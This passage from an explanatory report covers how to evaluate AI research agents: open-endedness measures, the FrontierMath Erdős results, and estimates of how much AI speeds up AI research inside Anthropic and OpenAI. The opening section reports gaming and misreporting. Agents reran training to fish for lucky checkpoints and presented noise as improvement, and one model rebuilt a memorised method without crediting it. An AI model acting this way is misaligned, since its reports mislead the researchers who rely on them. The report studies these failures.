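Part of the reported improvement came from luck. Both models repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless change look helpful by chance, as in the self-improvement loops. Epoch excluded these gains, which left Fable 5 with no improvement, although its write-up had reported one.

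The models' written reasoning shows that they knew what the reruns would do. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns briefly, and for only some of the results, while Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking but leave open whether the models meant to cheat or were confused.

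Both write-ups also described the new methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Few of the statements were false, but a reader who trusted them would still have been misled. A laboratory would therefore have to check the experiments itself, which would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents started with exciting claims and withdrew them when the evidence contradicted them. One possible reason for the difference is that agents in InnovationEval had to raise a number, while those in the shadow evaluations had to write a paper that a sceptical reviewer would accept. This is only a guess, because the tasks and most of the models also differed.

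### When the answer leaks into training

Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing its report, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the method's name but didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work. Epoch attributes most of the score to memory, so the result can't count as a discovery. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, gave up after several failed experiments, and presented as its main idea a different change that added little.

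These runs are still useful as a test of whether agents can turn a known idea into a working method. Neither model matched the original paper's result, and Fable 5 didn't match it even when Epoch gave it the paper's text, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle. The agents' trouble with implementation is surprising after the smooth engineering in the shadow evaluations. Getting experiments to run is apparently easier than getting a new training method to match its inventors' results.

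SDPO is also a high standard because it is a published success, and most attempts by researchers to beat a strong method presumably fail without anyone hearing of them. An agent that falls short of SDPO hasn't necessarily done worse than a typical researcher would with the same 3,000 GPU-hours. To find out, Epoch would have to give people the same problem and count their failures too.

### Research with automatic scores

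ResearchGym applies a similar idea to several papers and uses programs for all the scoring. Its tasks come from papers that leading machine-learning conferences chose for special presentation, and each paper's own solution shows what people achieved. An agent based on GPT-5 beat the baseline in one of 15 runs, three on each of five tasks. If the runs were independent, that result would be consistent with a success rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 32%. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but the low score shows that research tasks can be hard even when they are scored automatically.

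Agents did much better than people on one well-defined problem. Anthropic had agents study how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The measure is the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000.

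The comparison isn't even, since the agents worked for 800 hours in total and the researchers only tuned known methods. Still, a lead of that size suggests that agents can do at least some research. They seem to benefit greatly from having a score they can use to check whether each experiment helped. The TabPFN agent had no such score for its paper as a whole, and its reviewer kept returning the same "weak reject" whatever the agent changed.

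Agents in InnovationEval had a score but still found no useful method, which shows that a score alone isn't enough. In November, Synthetic Sciences introduced FrontierML, a set of 25 research challenges in which agents get 12 hours and have to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of its target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*.

### Expert review or a hidden result

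A hidden human result proves that a solution exists. When the TabPFN agent argued that its failures reflected a limit of the model, its reviewer could criticize the reasoning, but a working counterexample would have refuted the claim. SDPO is a known solution, so Sol and Fable 5 can't have failed because there was nothing to find. The agents' results are also scored on the same numerical scale as the human one, so other teams can run the test and dispute the size of the gap.

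A single score is useful only when it captures what the researchers achieved. An agent could find a simpler method that scores slightly lower, or show that the benchmark is faulty, and get little credit for a real contribution. Expert reviewers could recognise either contribution. They can also identify where the work went wrong, such as hand-picked data or a conclusion that didn't follow, which helps someone improve the agent more than a score of 15% does.

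In practice, scoring against the hidden result also required expert review. If people had not read the code and transcripts, Epoch would have credited Fable 5 with an improvement that was only noise and Astra with inventing a method that it had remembered. Shadow evaluations, whose reviewers already have their own hidden results, could report how much of the original finding the agent recovered alongside the overall score.

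Neither method measures progress over time well. A question loses much of its value once the human paper is public and newer models can train on it, so evaluators have to keep finding new questions. If agents do better on next year's questions, the agents may have improved or the questions may have been easier. Benchmarks avoid this ambiguity by keeping their tasks fixed, but InnovationEval can't reuse SDPO to tell whether Astra is a better inventor than Sol.

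## Novelty and learnability as measures of open-endedness

People choose the questions in InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations, but some systems choose their own, and a list of tasks written beforehand can't score those systems properly. If a system designed to invent walking problems starts inventing climbing problems, scoring it on a list of walking tasks would miss the change. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps writing new versions of itself, but its scores measure only how well those versions do on a coding test that people picked.

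Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Enhanced POET* that an open-ended system has no expected outcome to measure progress against. The steps towards a distant achievement also may not resemble it. For example, microwave ovens came from radar research, which would have scored zero on a list of cooking tasks.

### Evolutionary activity statistics

In the 1990s, researchers in artificial life, who build simulated organisms that reproduce and mutate, faced the problem of measuring open-endedness. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed measuring how long the components of an evolving system, such as species or traits, persist. Some components survive by luck, so the method subtracts the persistence that would occur without adaptation.

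*An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes the three resulting evolutionary activity statistics. Diversity is the number of components, mean cumulative activity is the average activity that components have built up over their lifetimes, and new activity comes from components that have recently established themselves. No single statistic is enough. For example, ten species that never changed would keep building up cumulative activity, but their new activity would be zero.

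A test based on these statistics counts evolution as unbounded if new activity stays above zero and either diversity or mean cumulative activity grows without limit. Bedau found that none of the artificial systems he tested met these conditions, including Tierra, in which small programs compete for computer memory. Most later systems also stopped producing greater complexity after a while, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025).

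*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends the test as the best available but notes that it doesn't show whether new traits build on old ones. A hundred unrelated inventions could therefore score the same as one idea developed through a hundred stages.

### Counting problems created and solved

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) is a program that generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It creates new courses by mutating existing ones, trains a walker on each, and sometimes replaces a course's walker with one from another course that performs better there.

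Enhanced POET, the 2020 version, treats a course as new if it changes which walkers do well. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground but steps easily over tall stumps. Suppose three walkers have scaled ranks of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on one course, and a second course reverses their order. The distance between the courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. A course that looks different but leaves the order unchanged has a distance of 0 from the first.

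Wang and colleagues measure progress by the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A course counts if it meets two conditions:

- It is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the walkers the run has produced so far.
- The system eventually solves it.

In five runs of each version, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, because its courses varied only in a few settings, such as stump height and gap width. Enhanced POET draws its terrain with a small neural network that can grow more complex, and its count was still rising after 60,000 rounds. Growth slowed slightly after 30,000 rounds because harder courses took longer to learn. Wang and colleagues expect this count to level off too, once there is no new passable terrain left to create.

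The later courses were also hard for standard training methods. Given as much computation as POET had used, these methods solved many of the early courses but did much worse on the middle and late ones. POET's walkers had solved all of them, which suggests that practice on earlier courses had helped.

ANNECS measures novelty only against the system's own walkers, so a course can count as new even if people would find it familiar. It also adds 1 for every qualifying course, however large or small the change.

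### An observer who tries to predict

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) judges novelty from the viewpoint of an observer outside the system. A system S produces a series of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃, …, such as designs, programs or research papers. An observer O studies the first t artifacts and forms a model, X̂ₜ, to predict a later artifact, X_T. The loss ℓ(X̂ₜ, X_T), or ℓ(t, T) for short, measures the prediction error. E[ ] is the average over the system's randomness.

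The series is novel if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". If the observer stops learning after artifact t, then for any later artifact T there is an even later one, T′, that is harder to predict.

The series is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Artifacts are learnable if, for a fixed artifact T, extending the history from t to t′ always improves the prediction of T. A system is open-ended for an observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

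Hughes and colleagues illustrate novelty and learnability with a student who reads another laboratory's papers. The work is novel if the papers keep getting more surprising relative to what the student knew at the start. It is learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student anticipate the later ones.

### Noise, repetition and accumulation

Three invented systems show when the inequalities hold and when they fail. The first prints one of eight symbols at random. The second repeats A, B, C forever. The third designs machines, and each new machine keeps every feature of the previous one and adds one more, chosen from two equally likely options. The observer has already worked out these rules. The loss is measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options.

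| System | Seen 10, predict the 20th | Seen 10, predict the 30th | Seen 15, predict the 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Repeating sequence | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Accumulating designs | 10 bits | 20 bits | 5 bits |

Novelty requires the loss to rise from the first column to the second, and learnability requires it to be lower in the third column than in the first. Only the accumulating designs meet both conditions. Their loss is always T − t bits, one for each feature the observer hasn't seen yet, so it grows with T and shrinks as t grows.

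An observer who doesn't know the rules at first can learn something from noise or repetition, such as how often each symbol appears. But this learning ends, and later symbols never become harder to predict than earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels of noise. It can keep surprising the viewer, but it isn't learnable, because past channels don't help predict the next.

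The definition still depends on accuracy, but it measures how accurately an observer predicts what the system produces. If the loss is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one, the average loss is one minus the observer's accuracy. On an ordinary benchmark, a system scores higher by giving more right answers. Under this definition, it must produce things that the observer predicts less and less accurately from a fixed history, but more accurately after further study.

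### Dependence on the observer

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself, kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, who improved by studying them. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it open-ended for those players, though only within Go. An observer who already knew perfect play would never find its strategies novel, and an average player would eventually stop learning from them.

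Learnability also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads progressively harder Wikipedia articles may learn for years, but a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. For that reader, having read more articles no longer makes later ones easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues reply that the result is objective once the observer is fixed, because other people can repeat the measurement. They suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions approached Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation and favours short ones, but they leave this as an open question. No computer can perform this method exactly. The observers they propose for practical use are human judges, language models, or a statistical model that learns from the artifacts as they appear.

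The first reply is convincing, but it makes the result depend on the observer, much as an agent's score depends on its harness. Two evaluators who use different judges may disagree about the same system and both be right, so a claim of open-endedness means little unless it specifies the observer.

### What a finite run can show

A finite run can't prove that a system will produce novelty forever, and it can't disprove it either, because a more surprising artifact might always come later. Learnability is easier to refute, since one reliable case in which a longer history made prediction worse is enough.

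Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a system to be finitely open-ended up to a time horizon τ (unrelated to METR's time horizon). They give AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, a horizon of about one month, because it produced new abilities for about that long in training before novelty began to level off. Taken literally, the novelty condition still fails at the end of a run because nothing comes after the last artifact, so an evaluator would have to look for a rising trend instead.

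They also consider the learnability condition strict, since every extra artifact must reduce the loss. A weaker version would allow a longer history not to reduce it, with some small probability δ.

An earlier paper, *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016), also avoids the need for an infinite run. It compares a system with an equivalent one cut off from its surroundings, which would be expected to repeat itself after a certain time. Evolution counts as unbounded if the system's patterns don't repeat within that time. For a large system, however, that time may be too long to test in practice.

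### Novelty without value

A growing record of coin flips would satisfy both inequalities, although it contains nothing worth knowing. If each entry copies all the earlier flips and adds one, the observer learns more with every entry, and the loss is T − t bits, as it is for the accumulating designs.

Hughes and colleagues account for interest through the loss, which measures only the features the observer wants to learn about. An observer with no interest in coin flips can choose a loss that ignores them. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose the loss without knowledge of the system, since otherwise it could disregard the artifacts and substitute its own inventions. This rules out the coin flips, but only because someone has decided beforehand what is worth predicting, and the inequalities provide no basis for that decision.

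Truong and Truong (2026), in *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings*, instead measure novelty together with success. Their test, Workshop World, generates design problems in which an agent has to combine materials into an object that meets set requirements. The ceiling is the highest difficulty at which the agent solves at least 70% of the problems. Its drift rate is

(ceiling in the last phase − ceiling in the first phase) / time between them

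If the ceiling rises from level 4 in phase 1 to level 7 in phase 4, the drift is one level per phase. Only successful solutions get a novelty score, so an agent gains nothing from strange designs that don't work. The score is one minus the similarity to the closest earlier solution.

A rising ceiling is good evidence of progress, but people still write the generator and decide what counts as harder. Difficulty in Workshop World combines the length of the plan, the number of requirements, the number of parts and the amount of hidden information, so evaluators must decide whether a longer plan is harder than an extra requirement. Truong and Truong report that rising ceilings went together with varied solutions, but they call this a qualitative pattern and don't name the systems that showed it.

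### Measurements on language-model systems

Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset, because it eventually stops surprising them. They acknowledge that retraining the model, or adding an outside check on its ideas, could change this. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places self-modifying agents and language models with memory partway between static models and open-ended systems.

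Some researchers have argued that a system satisfies the definition but have not measured whether it does. *ROTATE* (2025), which describes a method of training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, makes this kind of argument in an appendix.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a language model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds, with no set topic and no outside information. They did this three times with each of five models. They then converted each block of ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the block's meaning, and calculated the cosine distance between blocks, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

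The models kept using new words but soon stopped moving towards new meanings. On average, the last 500 rounds were only 0.192 away from the first ten. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged more widely, by 0.140 on the same scale.

Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways to restore variety, and none worked reliably. Raising the temperature (the randomness of word choice) from 0 to 2 gave the model Phi-4 about 36 times as many different words, but its distance from the starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. When they trained a model to be more diverse, separate runs moved further apart, but only because each repeated its own nonsense. An observer following one of those runs could soon predict it.

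These results are fairly strong evidence that closed conversations between models narrow. They are weaker evidence about agents that run experiments or use the internet, because those agents keep receiving new information. Kong and colleagues measured distance from a conversation's starting point rather than an observer's prediction error, and they did not test whether an observer could learn anything from the conversations. A conversation could change subject while staying equally far from its starting point, although a separate measure of the spread of meanings also fell slightly.

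*Entropy in Conversational AI* (2026) measures novelty as the share of word pairs in an agent's reply that the agent hasn't used before. An agent can score high by rewording the same idea, so counting new word pairs is a poor substitute for measuring novelty.

*TerraLingua* (2026) is closer to what Hughes and colleagues propose. A language model called the AI Anthropologist studies the texts that other agents produce in a simulated world and judges their novelty and complexity. It doesn't intervene, and the agents can't see its judgements, so they have less opportunity to game them. The Anthropologist may still miss what a person would notice, especially if it was trained on much the same text as the agents.

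People can also be the source of an agent's novelty. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) examined agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and interviewed some of their users. Interviewees whose agents ranked highest for novelty tended to value novelty for its own sake. An evaluator who credited all the novelty to the agents would miss the influence of users who wanted it and shaped their agents to produce it.

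### Open problems as a test of novelty

In mathematics, the observer can be everything mathematicians have published, which is more demanding. A proof of an open conjecture is new relative to that record, and a program can check that it is correct. In FrontierMath Erdős, a model has to prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Bloom chose them from 652 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, requiring that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 within $300 each.

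Nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 problems as of August 2026, so a model whose training data ended before then couldn't have memorised one. The benchmark may still miss some discoveries because it requires solutions in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Epoch also ran less systematic attempts, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra reportedly resolved five of the conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000. That is at least $44,000 per conjecture, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run. The extra attempts don't count towards the benchmark score because they varied in budget, setup and number.

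One of the five, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

A new result doesn't necessarily contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell whether a result contains a new idea. Astra disproved another conjecture in all six attempts, but Adamczewski and Bloom counted only three distinct arguments at first look.

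Experts can also judge whether other mathematicians can learn from a solution. When GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solved a different Erdős problem in April 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the work revealed a previously undescribed link between two areas of mathematics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, he thought the link would be useful well beyond the problem. Bloom has restated Astra's 1931 counterexample in terms of lattices, which he found more natural, but he says mathematicians have yet to digest the five solutions properly.

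Even a brilliant solution to one of these problems would not show open-endedness, because the definition requires a continuing series and the benchmark ends after 68 answers. Erdős and others posed the questions, and Bloom decided which were worth answering. He also chose problems that were meant to be independent, so that solving one wouldn't immediately solve another. This makes the score fairer but leaves little room for one result to lead to the next. Fewer problems are also left to test future models, since people or AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page. Many of those solutions came from a single release of results by an internal OpenAI model, which the company announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

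A test of open-endedness in mathematics would let the system pose its own questions and publish a long series of results. One group of mathematicians would read the first 50 results and another only the first ten, and both would try to predict the main ideas of the 60th and the 100th. The series would look open-ended if the 100th result was harder to predict than the 60th and the group that had read more predicted both better. The mathematicians would also have to judge whether the questions were worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in much of research mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it, and FrontierMath Erdős doesn't test the ability to find questions.

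## How much AI speeds up AI research inside companies

A model that can settle open conjectures doesn't necessarily help its developer build the next model sooner. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't be used to measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and only evidence from inside the companies can. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published some of their own figures, and METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Both the estimate and the share of the speedup that came from AI are uncertain.

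### Inputs, process and outputs

OpenAI divides its November account of research acceleration into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs include labour, data, computing power and AI agents. The process is the research itself, including the tasks that agents carry out. Outputs are the resulting improvements in models. A company can measure all three, but a large increase in one may accompany a small increase in another.

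The reason is that research has bottlenecks. Suppose that AI makes a share p of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If half the work on a project becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the constraint. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and computing power may become the next limit.

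The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If analysis becomes much faster, a researcher can run ten analyses instead of one, and the extra nine may have some value. The true gain could be somewhat more than 1.8, though still far below ten.

OpenAI's figures for agent use have grown the fastest. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at the company's public prices. By October the median was $2,400, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. In August the research organisation also ran 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every human workday. Failed runs count as much as successful ones of the same length. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

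The number of experiments run is a more direct measure of research progress than running time. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for research output. He finds that if each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output under every model he considered. He notes that others at METR disagree.

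A simple version of such a model shows how much depends on that condition. In it, research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else, so extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If agents write twice as many lines as people for the same function, eight times the lines is really only four times the code, and output doubles. If code also has a weight of one third instead of one half, output rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

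### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of its research process, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this measure along with others for how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it leads, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find the problem itself, then develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

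Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. By then, AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of it, but had not reached AL5 in any area measured. Even when AI leads, a person still writes the prompt and usually decides that the task is worth doing.

Anthropic built the index from internal records, such as Slack messages, and had its own models rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. If the models overstated Claude's contribution by the same amount each month, they would distort the index's level more than its trend. They could distort the trend if newer models gave more generous ratings, or if agents wrote more of the records they rate.

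Claude's share of the work can also rise because it does additional work, not because it replaces people. Suppose an index counts all tasks equally, and Claude leads 1 of 100 in February. Claude agents then take on 34 tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude now leads 35 of 134, or 26%, although people do the other 99 exactly as before. This may explain some of Anthropic's increase, because cheap agents make it worth doing checks and analyses that people used to skip.

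Even a real shift of work to Claude may have a modest effect on speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads had become instantaneous and nothing else had changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Help with the rest of the work would add to that. In the same month as the index, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, put the speedup at 1.5 or more. The share of work that Claude leads had risen more than 26-fold in the six months to August, so it's a very poor guide to the change in pace.

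### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at tasks researchers give them. An AI classifier examines records of agent sessions, looks for evidence of whether each task succeeded, and sorts the tasks by how long a person would have needed. In September OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which can make the published success rate differ from the true one. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

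From January to July, agents improved on most lengths of task but still needed a lot of steering. Over the last six months of the data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. According to OpenAI's November estimates, the rate at which agents finish on their own doubled to 46% between March and October for tasks of two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

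The rates vary widely with the kind of work. The rate for launching training runs comes from OpenAI's own summary, and the rest come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article from the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Agents succeed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
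| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives rates for broader categories, which range from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure, with analysis at 58%. The bottleneck formula implies that the low rates matter most, because a laboratory whose agents watch every training run perfectly still has to wait for someone to build the environments.

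With differences this large, the average success rate can rise without any agent getting better. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, the average would be 52%. If they gave them four monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, it would be 68%. OpenAI warns that part of its reported improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Such changes can also hide improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder problems. Rerunning a fixed sample of old tasks with each new model would separate improvements in the agents from changes in the tasks, although the sample would have the usual weaknesses of a benchmark.

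### What researchers say about their own productivity

Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the tools of early 2026, and their median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, according to METR's *Featured Research* page. The survey had one question about speed and three about value, because finishing a task five times faster adds little value if the task hardly matters. METR (2026) considers such surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. It worries mainly that people have trouble answering complicated quantitative questions.

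In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did real tasks with and without AI tools. They believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with them. The tools are much better now, so the size of that error is out of date. The trial still showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping.

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is double what staff reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company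 by the same factor.

The reports could be true even if the overall pace of research changed much less. If 55% of the research process ran 12 times faster and the rest didn't change, the bottleneck formula gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12), or about 2 times. People who answer such a poll may be thinking of the 55% that sped up.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep leading coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% when the question was about computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, a team of six with agents would match a team of ten without them, so agents would make each person 10/6, or about 1.7, times as productive. Larger teams usually produce less per person, which would lower the estimate. The trade was hypothetical, but people may find it easier to compare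 an agent with a colleague than to estimate how much faster they work.

In May METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research. Anthropic had cited a staff survey to help show that the risk was low. METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence either way because of its sample size, the coarseness of the question and the way Anthropic had framed it. Self-reports can therefore mislead both by exaggerating a speedup and by helping a company argue that none has occurred.

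### The slope of a capability index

Measuring outputs avoids these problems, because the question becomes whether the models themselves are improving faster. If a company's best score on a capability index such as Epoch's used to rise by 14 points a year and now rises by 28, its progress has doubled on that scale:

acceleration = slope after the change / slope before it

METR applied this to AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. AECI's slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times its earlier slope (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges the overall factor to be about two, based partly on evidence it can't publish, and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

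A slope takes time to measure because individual models fall above or below the trend. Suppose that their scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the company finishes a model every two months. The standard error of the new slope then shrinks as follows:

| Time since the change | Models | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 8.5 points a year |
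| 6 months | 4 | 5.4 points a year |
| 12 months | 7 | 2.3 points a year |

If the slope doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, the extra gain after four months is less than two standard errors and could be chance, but after a year it is unmistakable. A 30% acceleration adds only 4.2 points a year and would still be in doubt after twelve months. These figures assume that the evaluator knows the old slope exactly and knows when the change began. A finished model also reflects research from the months before it, so by the time the slope has clearly changed, the company has been working faster for quite a while.

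Claude Mythos Preview shows the danger of judging too early. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compared the model's index score with that of Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Taken as a rate, the title implies progress over four times as fast as usual, and the post converts the jump in score into a time horizon of 87 hours. But METR's slope for the whole year, which includes that jump, is 1.9 times the old one.

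Outsiders see the evidence later than the company does. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. METR also had scores for unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, and these also lie above the old trend. They account for much of the difference between METR's figure of 1.9 and the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in its documentation for Haiku 5.5.

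On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, the leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. That is about 1.17 times Epoch's own figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison gives no sign that the pace of progress has doubled at OpenAI, but it can't rule out a larger speedup there because it uses two versions of the index over overlapping periods.

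The old slope can be unrepresentative too. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Naam argues that much of the later acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. A company whose slope rises from 10 points a year to 20 has doubled its own pace, but it is only 1.4 times as fast as a competitor that was already gaining 14 points a year. METR is also concerned that the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, on which AI has probably improved more than on ordinary work.

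### How much of the acceleration AI caused

The slope could also have steepened because a company hired more people, bought better data or had a good idea. METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain the change, because Anthropic's compute has kept growing but no faster than before. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, but stresses that the figure is uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

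The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano dispute the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam reports their finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. METR has the advantage of having seen internal data on staff, compute and training efficiency, and a rise in total spending is compatible with steady growth in training compute. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR adds that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret what they saw.

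Progress can double without AI being responsible for the whole increase. If the total acceleration is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase over the old pace, its effect alone is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. With the same share, AI alone would have doubled the pace only if the total were 2.25, which is still inside METR's confidence interval. Anthropic's finding in September and METR's in November are therefore closer than they first appear, and the evidence isn't precise enough to show whether AI's true effect is above or below two.

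The comparison may also understate AI's contribution. Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025, so the old slope includes some of its help. A laboratory that stopped using AI might fall below that slope.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

Whether a doubled pace of research leads to a quadrupled one depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next. People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from better coding tools to runaway superintelligence. Naam recommends Tom Cunningham's guide to these meanings and proposes five types himself. They begin with productivity gains and increasing autonomy, where each further advance is harder to get, and end with a loop in which returns grow. Naam sees real progress on the early types and no sign of the last. In September he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain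 itself.

His disagreement with more alarmed readers is about two quantities. Suppose a gain of 14 index points multiplies research speed by s and makes the next 14 points d times harder to find. If the latest 14 points took T months, the next 14 will take T × d/s months.

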